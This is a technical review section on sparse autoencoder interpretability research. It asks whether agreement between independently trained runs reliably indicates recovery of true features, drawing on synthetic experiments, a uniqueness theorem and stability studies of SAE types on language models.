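The run in the last row makes the same kinds of mistake with different features, duplicating f3 and merging f1 with f4. It is exactly as good as the first run, but the two hardly agree.

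Runs can also recover every planted feature and still disagree if they have more latents than there are features. Suppose two SAEs with eight latents each learn all four features plus four unrelated directions. Both have a recovery of 1, but agreement averages over eight pairs of latents, and four of those pairs are only as similar as expected by chance.

Without surplus latents, good recovery does guarantee some agreement, because two directions close to the same feature must be fairly close to each other. If each dictionary has exactly one latent per planted feature, and the two recoveries are R₁ and R₂, the distances between unit vectors give

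agreement ≥ 2 (R₁ + R₂) − 3

Two runs that both have a recovery of 0.95 must therefore have an agreement of at least 0.80. If agreement is only 0.60, the average recovery of the two runs can't be above 0.90. Low agreement is thus evidence against recovery when the width is right, although the limit is loose. High agreement doesn't imply high recovery, as the first row of the table shows.

### Tests with planted features

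Song and colleagues compared the two scores on synthetic datasets of 50,000 points each. They drew random feature directions and gave each point a fixed number of active features with Gaussian strengths. That number was three in the smallest test and eight in the others.

| Test | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features in 8 dimensions, 16 latents, TopK SAE | 0.97 | about the same |
| 16 features in 8 dimensions, 16 latents, standard SAE | 0.63 | about the same |
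| 80 features, 160 latents | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 features, 80 latents | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the smallest test, the two scores also rose together during training. The TopK result is good evidence that runs that recover the planted features agree with one another. The standard SAE's result is much less informative, because 0.63 is about what random directions score in 8 dimensions. Unrelated dictionaries of this size would agree with one another about as well as they match the planted features. The negative strengths, which a ReLU latent can't represent, may also have lowered the standard SAE's scores.

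With 160 latents for 80 features, agreement makes the SAE look worse than it is. If the runs' errors are unrelated, latents from two runs that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same feature will have a cosine of about 0.95², or 0.90, with each other. The average would then fall to 0.77 if agreement among the 80 surplus latents averaged about 0.64. Several latents can match one feature well, and different runs end up with different sets of them, which Song and colleagues call selection ambiguity.

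With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores are low. But agreement could have been low even if every latent had matched a feature exactly, because different runs could have learned different sets of 80 features.

Runs are more likely to learn the same features when some features are more common than others. In another test, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten groups of 80 and made some groups much more common than others. Each data point contained eight features from a single group. The number of latents for a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group, which supplies 34% of the data, gets about 38 of the 80 latents, and the rarest gets one or two. Recovery was better for the common groups. In a larger test with a long tail of rare features, latents that fired more often also agreed better between runs.

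Song and colleagues say that agreement served as a "practical lower bound" on recovery in these experiments. The numbers fit, seemingly because the errors in different runs were mostly unrelated. Two latents with a cosine of c to the same feature then have a cosine of about c² to each other, which is lower than c. Squaring the recovery of 0.75 in the last test gives 0.56, close to the measured agreement of 0.60. If something pulls every run towards the same wrong direction, agreement can be higher than recovery.

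### The uniqueness theorem

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Their theorem, adapted from earlier work on sparse dictionaries, concerns two dictionaries of the same width that both reproduce a dataset exactly, using at most k directions per data point. The dictionaries must be the same up to order and scale under two conditions much like those of Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem:

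- In each dictionary, two different lists of at most k coefficients never produce the same data point. This is called the spark condition.
- The data contain a sufficiently rich set of sparse combinations. For a dictionary of width d, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set of k · C(d, k)² points exists, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from d.

If the planted dictionary has the same width and also satisfies the spark condition, both learned dictionaries must match it, so they recover the planted features as well as agree with each other. The theorem doesn't cover two dictionaries that agree but reconstruct the data imperfectly.

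The data requirement grows very quickly. It is 940,800 points for 16 latents with three active, about 19 times as many as the experiment used, and more than 10^360 points for 16,384 latents with 64 active. These amounts are sufficient but not necessary, and the small experiment succeeded with fewer points, so they don't show how much data a language-model SAE needs.

Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages a round-trip property, meaning that the encoder recovers any k-sparse list of activations from the vector the decoder produces from it. This property would imply the spark condition. A harder problem is that an SAE with a linear encoder can't have this property when there are more latents than dimensions and k is at least 2, because each encoder row would have to be perpendicular to every decoder direction except its own, as in the proof of the amortisation gap.

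Random directions normally satisfy the spark condition without the round trip when k is no more than half the number of dimensions. A TopK SAE with such a dictionary can't reconstruct every k-sparse input exactly, because that requires the round trip. The theorem therefore describes an ideal that a TopK SAE can only approach. Garfinkle and Hillar's version, which allows for noise, is closer to what an SAE does.

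### Stable but wrong

Correlated features are the natural test of whether agreement between runs can mislead. When an SAE has too few latents or too few active ones, mixing features that appear together reduces its error, so training favours a mixture in every run. Changing the starting weights doesn't change this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose, every run is also trained on the same data in the same order.

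In the largest comparison of agreement with recovery, Choi and colleagues trained seven methods in 16 synthetic settings, three times each. The correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for decoder directions and 0.99 for activations. But they chose the active features independently of one another, so the comparison does not cover features that tend to occur together. They also pooled easy and hard settings, and any two scores that fall as the problem gets harder will correlate across such a range. They note that agreement alone does not establish recovery.

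Song and colleagues used grouped data in which some features appear together, but they report how recovery varied between groups, not whether agreement between runs stayed high where features were mixed. *Sparse but Wrong* has suitable data to test this, with five SAEs trained at each L0 on correlated features, but it scores them against the planted features, not against one another.

The colours and shapes experiment by Anders and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. In one version, almost all of their SAEs learned clean diagonals. Any two of those SAEs would have an agreement of 1, but each would have a recovery of only 0.707. But the diagonals were arguably the better description of those data, so it is debatable whether the SAEs were wrong.

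The earlier two-feature example, with one active latent allowed, doesn't have that problem, because the planted features reconstruct its data perfectly at the right L0. The lowest error came from tilting one latent by 34.7 degrees and leaving the other exact, which gave a recovery of 0.91. Two runs have an agreement of 1 if they tilt the same latent and 0.82 if they tilt different ones. How reproducible a systematic error is can therefore depend on how many equally good ways there are to make it. The missing experiment, which would take little compute, is to train several SAEs on correlated features at an L0 that is too low and report both recovery and agreement.

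Whether agreement shows recovery matters for choosing L0. Song and colleagues report that agreement and recovery both fell on synthetic data when L0 was too low or too high, which would make agreement a good guide. On language models, agreement has mostly just fallen as L0 rises. Paulo and Belrose found this, as did Lim and colleagues, who counted about 64% of latents as stable at an L0 of 64, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. Someone who chose L0 by agreement would have picked the lowest value in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most published SAEs already have too low an L0, which is when latents mix features.

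The collapse at k = 256 may have a different cause. Lim and colleagues' activations have 512 dimensions, and the spark condition can't hold when k is more than half the number of dimensions. At exactly half, the condition can only barely hold, and many different dictionaries may fit the data about equally well.

### Why 30% and 0.80 are not opposites

The two best-known results on language models seem to conflict. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Song and colleagues reported agreement of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and concluded that high consistency is attainable.

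Paulo and Belrose's 30% is the fraction of latents that count as shared. They compute one best matching from the decoder directions and another from the encoder rows, and a latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Song and colleagues' 0.80 is an average of decoder cosines, so it includes partial matches and does not use the encoder.

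*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three criteria: the mean max cosine, the fraction of latents whose best cosine is above 0.7, and the stricter count of shared features. The choice of criterion can change the score considerably. For the two runs of the four-feature example that make different mistakes, these criteria give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.50 if each encoder row equals its decoder direction, while MCC gives 0.454. Yet the two runs have no latents in common. Most of the score comes from merged latents, whose cosine of 0.707 with one of their parts is just above the threshold.

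But different criteria explain only part of the gap. Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, and found that 42% of features were shared. The average cosine was 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average must have been between about 0.49 and 0.72, which is still below 0.80. In Song and colleagues' runs, 83% of pairs had a decoder cosine above 0.58.

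The remaining difference probably comes from the SAEs themselves. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and a different part of the network. For each type of SAE, they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as SAEs get wider, and their Llama SAEs were four times as wide as their Pythia ones.

Song and colleagues' result is still far above the chance level of about 0.15 for dictionaries of that size, and the matches seem to be meaningful. They had a language model describe each latent, then rate how similar the descriptions of matched latents were. The average rating rose from 1.7 out of 10 for the pairs with the lowest cosine similarities to 8.3 for the pairs with the highest. This shows that the runs found similar latents, but not whether those latents correspond to the network's own features.

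### Which type of SAE is more stable?

Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, with L1 SAEs more stable than TopK ones even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, side with Paulo and Belrose. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a latent with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% do. These are some of their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2:

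| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |

Part of the conflict may come from latents that rarely fire. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many such latents, which matched poorly and lowered the average.

Whoever is right about language models, the table suggests that stability is a poor basis for choosing a type of SAE. The L1 SAE was by far the most reproducible here, but it had the lowest MCC of the five types on SynthSAEBench. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the data and training differed, but they are what one would expect if L1 SAEs tend to make the same mistakes in every run.

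Duplicate directions can also raise agreement. Choi and colleagues' encoder-free method includes a penalty on similar directions. Without it, agreement on one image model rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were duplicates, compared with one in the full version. If two runs both contain many copies of the same few directions, one-to-one matching can pair the copies with one another. Removing duplicates before comparing the runs lowered the score for the version without the penalty.

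The full method had higher agreement between training runs than six types of SAE, on average across four vision and language models. But it had no consistent advantage in sparse probing, the benchmark score that tracked recovery best in Chanin's tests. If the higher agreement reflected much better recovery, sparse probing scores would probably have improved somewhat too.

### Changing the matching rule

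Whether latents are matched one-to-one or to their closest counterparts has made little difference in these comparisons. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of common features hardly changed when they used each latent's closest counterpart instead of the Hungarian algorithm. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents matched under the two rules overlapped by 98%. Choi and colleagues got the same ranking of methods when they matched latents by the inputs on which they fire instead of by direction. Changing the threshold alters the percentages much more, but it did not change the ranking of SAE types in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests.

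Requiring the encoder and decoder matchings to coincide is a weaker test than it sounds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Both matchings choose the same partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
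| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million tokens, two thirds of the latents had a consistent partner, but the average decoder cosine similarity was only 0.45. The paper takes this to mean that SAEs learn recognisable counterparts before they learn the exact directions.

The runs may also agree because they started from the same random weights. The experiment varied only the data, and in two of the paper's three examples of matched latents, both latents have the same index, such as 2782. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. Two latents that had moved only a little from a shared starting direction would match in both the encoder and the decoder, whatever they had learned. One of the same-index pairs had an average cosine below 0.2, and its two latents had clearly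 different descriptions.

Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier study that matched latents across the layers of a model. They learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every SAE in the collection the study relied on. Agreement between runs can be evidence about the data only if the runs have different starting points.

### What unstable latents are

Low agreement is easier to interpret when there is nothing to find. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well. The abstract of the conference version of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a null check and a "practical faithfulness filter". The experiment supports the null check well, but a stability filter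 would keep any mistake that all the runs share and discard true features that only some of them find.

Some unstable latents look like real features. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with 87% accuracy, but the latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. The share of an SAE's latents with no counterpart in any other run fell from 58% when the SAE was compared with one other run to about 35% when it was compared with eight. Many latents that look like artefacts in a comparison of two runs therefore turn up again when more runs are added.

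On average, though, unstable latents matter less. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, with 96 runs, they fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their lower frequency. With longer training, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

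Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different choices of axes within the same subspace. To test this, they planted 80 ordinary features in 32 dimensions, plus 20 that lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the planted directions poorly. Here, low agreement correctly indicated low recovery of individual features.

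But rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. If every run had placed four latents at right angles in the plane, every direction in the plane would have been within 45 degrees of one of them. That is a cosine of at least 0.707, which is enough to count as a match, so all the latents there would have reappeared. Either the runs had very few latents in the plane, or many of the latents pointed partly out of it. On GPT-2, the subspaces are also far larger than a plane. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

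Comparing runs multiplies the compute needed for training, but a single run may reveal much of the same information. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which latents would be stable from six statistics of one SAE. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other starting points. But the classifier's training labels were based on agreement between runs, so they would also count any mistake the runs share as a stable feature.
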